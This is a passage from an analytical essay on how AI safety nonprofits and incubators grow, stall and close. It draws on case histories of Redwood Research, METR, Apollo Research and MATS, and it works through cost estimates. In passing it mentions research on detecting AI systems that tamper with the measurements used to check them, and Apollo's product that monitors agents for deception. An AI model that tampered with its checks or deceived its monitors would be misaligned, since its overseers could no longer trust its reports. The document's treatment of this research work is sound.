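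Catalyze was such an incubator, and it was partly influenced by Ambitious Impact. Its founder, Alexandra Bos, had reached roughly the top 3 percent of more than 1,000 applicants in Charity Entrepreneurship's selection process the year before.

Ambitious Impact has also published a plain statement that it lacks founders, which no AI safety incubator seems to have done. In *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders*, Williamson and Farestvedt (2025) said the organization had four ideas for animal charities and the capacity to launch all four, but expected to struggle to find people to lead them. Most applicants preferred global health, so an incubator can evidently have plenty of applicants and still lack founders for a particular kind of work. The next round, an eight-week program that starts in February 2027, is for animal charities only, according to the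 EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact*.

AI safety programs publish less revealing figures. Catalyze had over 200 applicants but did not say how many it would have admitted with more places. Seldon wanted five to ten teams for its second group and took six. It had feared that promising founders would join AI companies instead, which could explain the number, but a small budget or a high standard could explain it just as easily.

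### What the programs report

The programs themselves reported nearly all the published results. The exception in the table is Halcyon, whose results come from a list by Ryan Kidd in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*.

| Program | Reported results | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Over 200 applicants, 11 organizations, founders' progress sped up by 11 months on average | Staff, survival, total money raised |
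| Seldon Lab | First group raised over $10 million and sold to Anthropic and xAI | Staff, survival, how much each company raised |
| BlueDot | 50 participants, over $10 million raised from outside funders | Number of organizations, staff, survival |
| Halcyon Futures | Helped launch at least seven organizations, including Goodfire and Transluce | How much it contributed to each |
| MATS | About 10 percent of alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organizations | Staff, survival, how many founders shared an organization |

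Catalyze has published the most detail. It wanted $635,000 for the pilot, including $149,000 for participants' accommodation in London and $146,000 for their stipends. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000, a fifth of that, and planned a smaller version. The program ran from November 2024 to February 2025, partly online and partly in London.

Catalyze Impact introduced the 11 organizations soon afterward. They included a company building tamper-proof boxes for AI chips, a nonprofit protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and a group recording the brains of mice in the hope of one day simulating a brain. At least six were nonprofits or expected to become one. Most wanted between $100,000 and $700,000 to begin properly. The three that Catalyze later picked out received a total of about $315,000 through its donors, while their founders had been seeking about $1.4 million.

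Matching co-founders was one of Catalyze's main purposes, but at least seven of the 11 organizations listed a single founder. Two of those founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, soon began working together at Coordinal, which seems to have reduced the number of organizations to ten. Mehta later split from his co-founders, and Coordinal failed. Catalyze had hoped that three in five participants would find a co-founder and still be working with them four months after the program, but it does not seem to have said whether that happened.

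Before the program, Catalyze also aimed for at least 30 percent of the new organizations to each raise more than $1 million within a year, and for at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years. Its later update instead reported that, after the London phase, 85 percent of participants thought it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. They did not yet know whether their organizations would last.

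The funding figures from Seldon and BlueDot are also hard to interpret. BlueDot's $10 million averages $200,000 per participant, but two of the 50 participants could have raised most of it. Some participants may already have had funders when they arrived, since BlueDot accepts existing co-founders.

Founders can reasonably take help from more than one program, so adding up the programs' results would count some organizations more than once. Luthien took part in Catalyze's pilot and then pitched at Seldon Lab's second demonstration day in April 2026, and its founder is also counted among the MATS alumni who started organizations. Lucid Computing was in Seldon's first group, and Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch it. TamperSec, which makes the boxes for AI chips, went through both Catalyze and def/acc.

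MATS is hard to compare with incubators because it aims to train researchers, though some of them become founders. If the ten or so founders among 100 of its fellows worked in pairs, they would start about five organizations. Catalyze started about twice as many from a much smaller group, but everyone in that group wanted to found something. A fairer comparison would be with MATS graduates who wanted to start an organization and did not enter an incubator. Apollo Research came out of MATS in this way.

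### What founders would have done anyway

Kidd cited the great companies that the accelerator Y Combinator has produced in reply to the claim that great founders succeed without help. This does not settle the matter, because Y Combinator has an enormous number of applicants and may simply choose well. Kidd's own experience is better evidence. He thought that without a workshop run by Lightcone Infrastructure in the winter of 2021 to 2022, he would have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow. A founder who already knows the main funders would gain much less from the same workshop.

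Catalyze's organizations probably differ in the same way. Mehta said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without the program. But TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the program began, and already had help from elsewhere. Catalyze did not create TamperSec, though it may have improved it or sped up its progress.

Kran was unusually specific about Seldon's effect on its first group of companies. He claimed that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6 percent of the $10 million or more that the companies raised. He also credited Seldon with Workshop Labs's funding round and said that the company had reported this independently. He said Seldon did less to change the founders' strategies, because they had strong and usually good opinions of their own.

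An incubator's successes can come entirely from selection. Suppose 200 people apply, and 40 of them would found a lasting organization with or without help. If the incubator picks ten people, including seven of those 40, it will report a 70 percent success rate even if its program helped no one. The success rate among the 190 people it rejected will be 17 percent.

Economists have found ways around this problem for ordinary start-ups. Start-Up Chile, a government program, gave young companies cash and shared office space without taking equity, and gave some of them training and closer guidance too. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee, in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), compared companies whose selection scores fell just above and just below the cutoff. Such companies should be about equally good, so any later difference is probably due to the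 program. They found no evidence that cash and office space alone improved performance, but companies that also got the training did better.

Grants alone had a larger effect in Nigeria. David McKenzie's *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017) studied a national business plan competition that chose some of its winners by lottery from the semifinalists. Winners received almost $50,000 on average. Over three years they were more likely to start a business and keep it open, and the chance that the business had ten or more workers rose by over 20 percentage points. The two results may differ because the Nigerian entrepreneurs had fewer other ways to raise money. If so, a grant may help an AI safety founder who is living on savings more than one whom several funders already want to support.

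Survival can also be a misleading measure. In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* (2020), Sandy Yu compared companies from accelerators with similar companies outside them. Those from accelerators closed earlier and more often, which Yu attributed to their founders learning sooner whether the company was any good. Her comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because the two groups may have differed in ways she couldn't see. But closing early frees founders for other work, so an AI safety incubator with many early closures might still be effective.

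These studies give some reason to expect guidance to help new organizations more than office space does. Constellation's residency has no curriculum, but each team regularly meets with a staff member who knows its plans, and reviews its progress around the fourth month. This support may provide some of the benefits that training did in Chile. Advice may not help research nonprofits as much as it helps companies, though, because a company can test advice on its customers within weeks.

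An AI safety incubator could run a similar comparison cheaply by keeping its selection scores and, two years later, contacting the applicants who narrowly missed a place. One group of 20 would be too small to show much, so several programs would have to combine their records.

### The cost of an additional organization

Suppose an incubator spends $1.5 million, including seed grants, on ten organizations. Four in ten survive, and half of the survivors would have existed anyway. The program has then added two surviving organizations:

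10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.

Each of the two organizations cost $750,000 ($1.5 million ÷ 2). Dividing the same budget by all ten organizations would give $150,000 each. These inputs are illustrative. The table changes one input at a time, then uses Catalyze's published figures where they exist.

| Case | Surviving organizations added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | $750,000 |
| 20 percent survive | 1 | $1,500,000 |
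| 60 percent survive | 3 | $500,000 |
| One in ten survivors would have existed anyway | 3.6 | $417,000 |
| Nine in ten survivors would have existed anyway | 0.4 | $3,750,000 |
| Catalyze's planned budget, ten organizations | 2 | $317,500 |
| The same, plus $315,000 in seed money | 2 | $475,000 |

The last two rows still assume that 40 percent survive and that half of the survivors would have existed anyway, because nobody has published the real rates. They also use the $635,000 Catalyze wanted rather than what it spent, which was probably less. But they leave out the unpaid time of Catalyze's mentors and advisers. Some of those mentors lead research organizations and could have spent the time supervising their own staff.

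The calculation leaves out the benefit to organizations that would have existed anyway. Catalyze Impact reported that its program had either made participants' organizations possible or saved them an average of 11 months. If the program helped two of the four survivors in the original example start 11 months earlier, it added 1.8 years of work in total. Over four years, the two additional organizations would add eight years of work between them. Counting the faster starts raises the benefit by about 23 percent, if the participants' estimate is right. Their estimate may well be too high, since the program lasted only about three months and founders had little basis for guessing how long they would have taken alone.

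The number of research posts an incubator adds depends on how many researchers the surviving organizations hire and whether those researchers would otherwise have found equal work. If each of the two additional organizations employed 12 researchers, half of whom would have found equal work elsewhere, the incubator would have added 12 posts at a cost of $125,000 each. That covers only starting the organizations. If each researcher then cost $250,000 a year, donors would need $6 million a year to employ all 24, four times what they had spent on the incubator.

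## Organizations that stalled and organizations that grew

If a lack of managers limits the growth of research organizations, some of them should stall when their founders can no longer manage everyone, then grow again once they hire managers. But organizations also stall when they run out of money, when their research disappoints, when staff leave for AI companies, or when the founders decide that a small team works better. Identifying the cause usually requires an account from someone who was there.

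Redwood Research's leaders have described in unusual detail how the organization grew, shrank and grew again. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed this history in part of *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation of nearly four hours that they recorded in about August 2025 and published five months later.

### Redwood's plan to double every six months

Redwood had six or seven staff in mid-2021, and its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months. Doubling from six at that rate would have given Redwood 96 technical staff by mid-2023 and about 1,500 by mid-2025, more than twice as many as the whole field had then.

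| Time | Staff | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 | First large research project begins |
| January 2022 | About 12 | First doubling complete |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, including interns | Second doubling almost complete |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time | First paper on AI control |
| After that | Essentially Shlegeris and Greenblatt | A third researcher leaves for Anthropic |
| About August 2025 | 12 full-time, plus interns and MATS fellows | Control research, with plans for some further growth |

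Shlegeris said that growth had seemed good at the time. Donors had plenty of money, talented people were entering the field, and FTX was near its peak. He also expected Redwood to quickly become better than other organizations at managing large amounts of safety research. He now calls the plan foolish. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive in those years, held similar views and wrote that he was excited about organizations that concentrated on alignment research and were willing to hire more people.

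Redwood Research had more managers than most organizations of its size. In an early job advertisement, it named Thomas as chief executive, Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. Redwood also ran Constellation, which was then a shared office. It ranked the advertised vacancies by how much it wanted applicants, with a generalist for Redwood and Constellation first, ahead of researchers and engineers. The other three posts, including an operations manager and a sous chef, were all at Constellation.

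### Why Redwood shrank

Many of the 20 people were interns or part-time staff who left when their terms ended. Others left because Redwood lost confidence in its research. Its first project used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training the model on them. The project went badly enough that everyone working on it eventually left.

Redwood had also put much of its staff on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Shlegeris and colleagues devised a way to score researchers' explanations of how models work, and the explanations scored poorly. Greenblatt tried to work out how very small models choose between "is" and "was", and found a tangle of minor rules that he couldn't summarize. In December 2022, during a week's break in a training course that Redwood was running on interpretability, Shlegeris wondered whether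 the research deserved so much effort. Some of the interpretability staff then wanted to leave, and Shlegeris wanted some of them to leave, often the same people.

A later project tried to detect AI systems that tamper with the measurements people use to check them. Greenblatt thought the project had more people than it could use well, because the researchers were still confused about the basic concepts. A research manager could have kept the project on schedule but probably couldn't have cleared up that confusion.

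After finishing the first control paper, Redwood's leaders seriously considered dissolving the organization and joining AI companies to put their ideas into practice there. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was that they weren't secure at all. This made people less keen to join and Redwood less keen to hire.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation for why Redwood's staff shrank. By early 2023 Redwood had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy and about a third of it for Constellation. FTX's foundation had promised another $6.6 million that never arrived. Losing that money may have made Redwood's leaders more cautious, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not mention it when they explained the decline.

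Their account somewhat supports the view that Redwood lacked senior researchers. In its early years, Redwood had serious talks about hiring Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, two experienced safety researchers, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thought either of them would have made a larger staff work far better, partly by challenging how Redwood did research. He imagined Perez insisting on short projects that produced results quickly. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez had much less experience in 2022 than he has now and might not have pressed the point.

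Outside critics reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They blamed a shortage of senior machine-learning researchers for at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They also said that Redwood had let some of its more experienced researchers go, and that many projects in the training course failed because participants had too little guidance. The critics relied partly on private conversations, and Redwood puts more weight on the choice of research. But both see research judgment as the main problem, and neither blames a lack of operations staff.

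Part of the decline was deliberate. Shlegeris and Thomas made most of the hiring decisions until early 2023. Around then Greenblatt, who was more skeptical of a large staff, became more involved. Thomas and Shlegeris also came to think that they had employed too many people and lost focus. Redwood still produced influential work with a smaller staff. It had four full-time employees when the paper that launched its control research came out.

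### How Redwood grew again

The new staff wrote, ran small experiments and managed MATS fellows. In an early project, several researchers had little experience and people kept joining and leaving. Shlegeris had also built a poor first version of the test environment, which wasted some of their effort. Greenblatt concluded that the project would have gone faster with a few people who gave it most of their time. But, as Penrose would have expected, many of those researchers have since become much better and now do productive work at Redwood.

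Redwood Research has begun to divide the leadership of its research. MATS's *Redwood Research*, a page for prospective fellows, lists Julian Stastny as the leader of one of Redwood's control teams. Redwood's short profile *Buck Shlegeris* gives his title as chief executive but describes his job as research and writing. Redwood's careers page has a section for generalist and operations jobs alongside the technical ones.

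Shlegeris still worried about money in 2025. He and Greenblatt discussed a dataset that might cost $1 million. Shlegeris thought it would be worth having one employee work full-time for two weeks to perhaps halve the price. Greenblatt was more tempted to pay the full price and save the time. Shlegeris said that friends at Open Philanthropy seemed to think he should feel sure of getting money, but he didn't. If other founders feel the same way, organizations may be planning on less money than donors have available.

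Shlegeris saw recruitment from AI companies as Redwood's biggest question about growth. The people he most wanted worked at Anthropic, but he didn't try to persuade them to leave because he wasn't confident enough that they should. Greenblatt said that ordinary chief executives make such pitches with far more confidence than the facts justify. He wanted to recruit more forcefully without saying anything he didn't believe. Kidd had argued that people who worry about AI tend to be too cautious to make natural founders, and Shlegeris's account is a rare first-hand example of such caution slowing recruitment.

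### METR

METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. It had 31 staff in the September 2025 count, making it one of the largest independent technical organizations in the field.

METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February that it was investing heavily in hiring. The newest AI models could already do almost all of its enlarged set of test tasks, so it needed to design much longer tasks. It was also starting to study how AI systems are likely to behave, as well as what they can do.

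According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, the organization had hired researchers, some straight from leading doctoral programs, and given permanent jobs to some of its best contractors. It had also hired an experienced chief operating officer and someone who had founded a nonprofit. METR credited generous donors and strong interest from candidates.

The new chief operating officer may have ended METR's long search for a director of operations. If both posts were meant to fill the same gap, filling it took about seven to ten months. During that time METR still carried out its largest project so far, an assessment of the risks from internal AI systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The gap evidently didn't stop METR from growing, although the other leaders may have spent a good deal of time covering for it.

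METR may have hired people whom other organizations could have used. The founder it hired could perhaps have started something else, and its technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra, formerly a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Someone involved in hiring at METR said that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, because people can spend years in the field on short projects, in grantmaking or looking for work.

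METR will also get less of the AI industry's new wealth than other organizations might. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, because it assesses those companies' models. It depends on other donors and a small contract with the European AI Office.

### Apollo Research, MATS and FAR.AI

Apollo Research had senior operations help almost from the start, and by September 2025 it had about 19 full-time staff.

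Apollo Research continued hiring, with a recruitment round that closed in January 2026 for engineers in London and someone to manage its relations with American intelligence agencies. It said its internal software had allowed its research to grow and had greatly sped up its evaluations of AI models. Better tools can partly make up for a lack of managers, because they let each researcher do more without giving managers more people to supervise.

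In another notice, Apollo Research advertised for an engineering manager to join the team behind Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents for deception and other misbehavior. Apollo said it was expanding the team because of customer demand. The timing fits the 2024 interviews, in which organizations began to badly need managers and communicators as they approached 20 staff. But the job was to manage product engineers, and a software company outside AI safety might have needed the same hire at that size.

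MATS had about 20 staff in the same count, and has filled some of its management posts from within. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that MATS had accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27 percent for winter 2026. Mentor applications were growing by about 50 percent a year. So the number of willing mentors probably didn't limit the size of MATS, although the number of good ones may have. Mentoring a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years, so these figures are weak evidence about research supervision at other organizations.

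FAR.AI, founded in 2022, had about 15 staff in the count. The figure may be too low, because FAR.AI also runs a shared workspace and the count focused on technical work. Habryka's remark that FAR.AI can absorb large numbers of people suggests that outsiders, at least, don't see it as short of managers.

### Growing without more staff

Kairos stayed very small on purpose, with three staff in January 2026. It designed its programs to cost little for each extra participant. By then, Pathfinder, its program for university group organizers, had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and SPAR, which trains researchers part-time, had grown fivefold.

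By September 2026, Kairos was advertising ten posts, several of them for program heads and managers, although its staff numbers alone had made it look stalled. By then it had also taken on programs that need more staff per participant, including the Generator Residency and a series of workshops. If Kairos still had only three staff when it advertised, and each hire took a tenth of one person's working year, filling all ten posts would take a third of each staff member's time for a year.

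According to the 2025 count, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended its technical research, which had about 10 staff, in 2024 and began an advocacy group of about five under the same name that year. This looks like a closure in a table of research staff, but MIRI still exists.

### The growth rates against the limit

In the earlier example, where each manager had six reports and each hire took a tenth of a manager's year, growth was limited to 33 percent a year. The table compares that limit with each organization's average annual growth from its founding year to 2025. Starting sizes are uncertain for most of these organizations, so the table shows one rate assuming five people at the start and another assuming ten.

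| Organization | Founded | Staff in September 2025 | Yearly growth from 5 | Yearly growth from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2023 | 31 | 149% | 76% |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 | 95% | 38% |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | 15 | 44% | 14% |
| MATS | 2021 | 20 | 41% | 19% |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | 10 | 19% | 0% |

METR and Apollo grew faster than 33 percent a year, even if they began with ten people. Small teams can grow this fast when everyone helps with hiring. When Redwood had 12 staff, doubling in six months meant 12 hires, or 1.2 years of one person's time. Two managers with six reports each have only one year of combined working time in six months, so they could not have done it alone. Shared among all 12 people, the work would take a fifth of everyone's time.

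Redwood's row also shows that an average can hide large swings. Counting interns, Redwood more than tripled in its first year. It shrank by about 80 percent over the next year and a half, then tripled again by August 2025. Overall, it grew from six staff in mid-2021 to 12 in August 2025, or about 18 percent a year, which is close to the average for the field's technical staff.

Large organizations can grow quickly too. OpenAI and Anthropic already had hundreds of employees in 2023, and according to 80,000 Hours, each has increased its staff roughly five- to tenfold since then. Over three years, that is 71 to 115 percent a year. These companies can pay far more than a nonprofit, attract managers from other technology companies, and employ recruiting departments, which reduce the time other managers spend on each hire. Their growth is evidence against a fixed ceiling of 33 percent a year, but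 it is compatible with the argument that nonprofits grow slowly because they can't afford or attract the same help.

The unnamed nonprofit that planned in 2026 to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year would be a better test, since few AI safety nonprofits have tried to grow so fast from that size. Suppose it has 33 staff who manage nobody and seven managers, and wants to keep the same proportions. It then needs another 33 staff and another seven managers. If six people leave during the year, it also needs six replacements. At a tenth of a manager's year for each ordinary hire and three-tenths for each manager, the total is

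39 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.3 = 6 manager-years.

The seven managers would spend 86 percent of their time on hiring and settling in new people. If all 40 staff shared the work, it would take 15 percent of each person's time. The organization could also hire most of the new managers first, so that they could help hire and settle in the others. Because 80,000 Hours did not identify the nonprofit, outsiders cannot check whether it kept to the plan.

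### Whether organizations stall near 20 staff

If organizations often stall near 20 staff because they lack managers, many should be just below that size and few just above it. The September 2025 count has this pattern. Of the 70 technical entries, eight have 15 to 20 staff, none has 21 to 28, and six have 29 or more.

The pattern is weak evidence, though. Three of the eight are a team at OpenAI, a center at Stanford and a professor's group, and their sizes depend on a company or a university. Among the other five, Apollo was two years old and Transluce, an interpretability organization, was one, so they may have still been growing through that range. Many of the figures are also rough guesses. Three of the six largest entries are AI companies' safety teams or a government institute, and a fourth is the larger of the two entries for Apart Research.

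The individual histories don't show a common turning point either. Redwood did start shrinking at about 20 people, but it had a chief operating officer by then, and its leaders blamed the research. METR passed 30 before it hired an experienced chief operating officer, although other people may have done much of that job until then. Apollo had a chief operating officer when it was much smaller and advertised for an engineering manager at roughly 20 people. MATS is the closest match, with about 20 staff and several people promoted into management, but it also supports about 100 fellows at a time, so its managers look after far more people than just the staff.

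These differences make sense if the need for managers depends on how varied the work is. Twenty researchers on one agenda can share a supervisor, a weekly meeting and a set of tools, but a group of 15 that runs a research program, a workspace and a conference may need three managers.

### The organizations that left no history

All the organizations with a detailed history survived. The AI safety founders Kidd considers successful include those of Redwood, METR, Apollo, FAR.AI and MATS. If Redwood's leaders had dissolved it in 2023 and joined AI companies, as they considered doing, they would probably never have recorded a long conversation about its history. A later observer might have blamed its closure on competition from those companies and missed the failed projects that came first.

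Only a few founders, such as those of Arkose and Coordinal Research, have written accounts of their organizations' closures. Other projects leave only an abandoned website, or nothing at all if they never got beyond an idea.

Missing closures also inflate growth figures for the whole field. Of the 70 technical entries in the 2025 count, 25 began in 2021 or earlier, and only three have a closing date. Going from 25 organizations in 2021 to 68 active ones in 2025 is growth of 28 percent a year. If ten more organizations existed in 2021 but failed and were left off the list, the starting number was 35 and the growth rate was 18 percent.

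Survivors' explanations can mislead as well. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the two people who stayed, know that control research worked out well for Redwood, which makes the projects they abandoned look like obvious mistakes. The 2023 critics described substantial layoffs and put more weight on dismissals than Shlegeris and Greenblatt did. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes much of the published material on hiring in the field as outdated or unreliable, and histories told years later by the people in charge have a similar weakness.

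Even a perfect account of a few organizations could not measure how often a shortage of managers is to blame. Suppose that it causes 45 percent of all stalls, and somebody investigates five stalls chosen at random. There is still a 5 percent chance that it caused none of them:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

Funders are better placed to find out. A large funder could record, for every organization it supported in 2022, how many staff it had each year, when it hired its first manager and why its size changed. The sample would include failures because the funder chose the organizations before anyone knew which would last. It would still miss people who never received a grant. The best records of them are probably the applications that funders and incubators turned down.
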